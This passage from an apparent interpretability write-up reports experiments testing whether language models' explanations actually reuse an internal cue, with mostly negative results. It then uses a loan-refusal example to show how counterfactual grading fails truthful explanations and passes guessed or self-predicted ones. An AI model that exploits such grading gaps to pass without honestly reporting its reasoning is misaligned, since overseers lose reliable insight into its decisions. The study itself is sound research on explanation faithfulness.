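- **A few components carry the effect.** In one set of questions, the most important components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components did. In a separate check the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.
- **Activations from the answer affect the explanation.** Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run shifted the explanation's measured output by 0.194. But activations from a run whose cue named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect was unrelated to which option the cue named.
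- **The model's internal state encodes the cue.** A fitted set of directions in the model's internal space predicted almost perfectly how the state changed when the cue named a different option (*R*² of 0.94 to 0.97). Eftekharizadeh then edited the state along those directions to see whether the explanation would change.

The first two kinds of evidence failed during development, and only the third reached the final test on held-out questions in all three main models. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect, and the effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

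Llama-3.2-3B had the largest effect, but it was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. It was clearly larger than that of a random direction chosen to resemble the model's normal activity, a control many researchers would accept as sufficient. Eftekharizadeh also repeated the fitting with scrambled labels, so that the resulting direction no longer represented which option the cue had named. This scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, above the limit of half set in advance.

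A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, partly passed. Replacing the part of its state that encoded the cue with the version for a different cue had about 0.05% of the effect of actually changing the cue, which met the standard. Erasing that part did not meet the standard. The replacement was roughly three times as large as the scrambled control edit and twelve times as large as the random one, so its size may explain the result.

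Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the explanation reuses the cue, and leaves open whether it does. The edits were simple changes at one position, and the explanation might use the cue through a more complicated route. The experiment also held the answer at X, so models sometimes had to explain an answer they would not have chosen. Changing the cue to name another option also made it disagree with X, so even a clean pass could reflect the disagreement rather than the option named.

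### How the grade fails true reports and passes guesses

Without internal evidence, a grader has only the model's answers to edited inputs. The grader may therefore fail an explanation that correctly reports the process, because another feature would have produced the same answer after the edit. The grader may also pass an explanation that the model reached by guessing or inference rather than through introspection.

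Suppose a lender's model refuses 100 applicants. In 80 cases, only the income was too low. In the other 20, the model found a bad credit score and stopped there, but the income was also too low. The grader changes the feature that each explanation names and checks whether the model now approves the loan. One explainer always blames the income, and another truthfully names whatever the model used:

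| Refusals | Feature used | Always "because of the income" | Truthful report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Income | True, passes | "Because of the income": true, passes |
| 20 | Credit score | False, fails | "Because of the credit score": true, fails |
| **Share that pass** | | **80%** | **80%** |

The two explainers get the same grade on every application, although one is right about the process in all 100 and the other in only 80. Changing both features together would show that the remaining 20 applicants each had two problems, but not which one the model found first.

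A more varied sample makes guessing easier to detect. If the grader adds 80 refusals in which debts alone were decisive, the explainer that always cites income passes in 80 of 180 cases (44%), while the truthful explainer passes in 160 (89%).

This doesn't detect self-prediction, because a model that accurately predicted its own decisions would also pass in those 160 cases. For the 20 applicants with two problems, it could explain that correcting either one alone would not have been enough. That statement is true, useful to the applicant and easy to confirm with edited inputs. The model could therefore score 100%, higher than the truthful explainer, without reporting which feature the lender's model had used.
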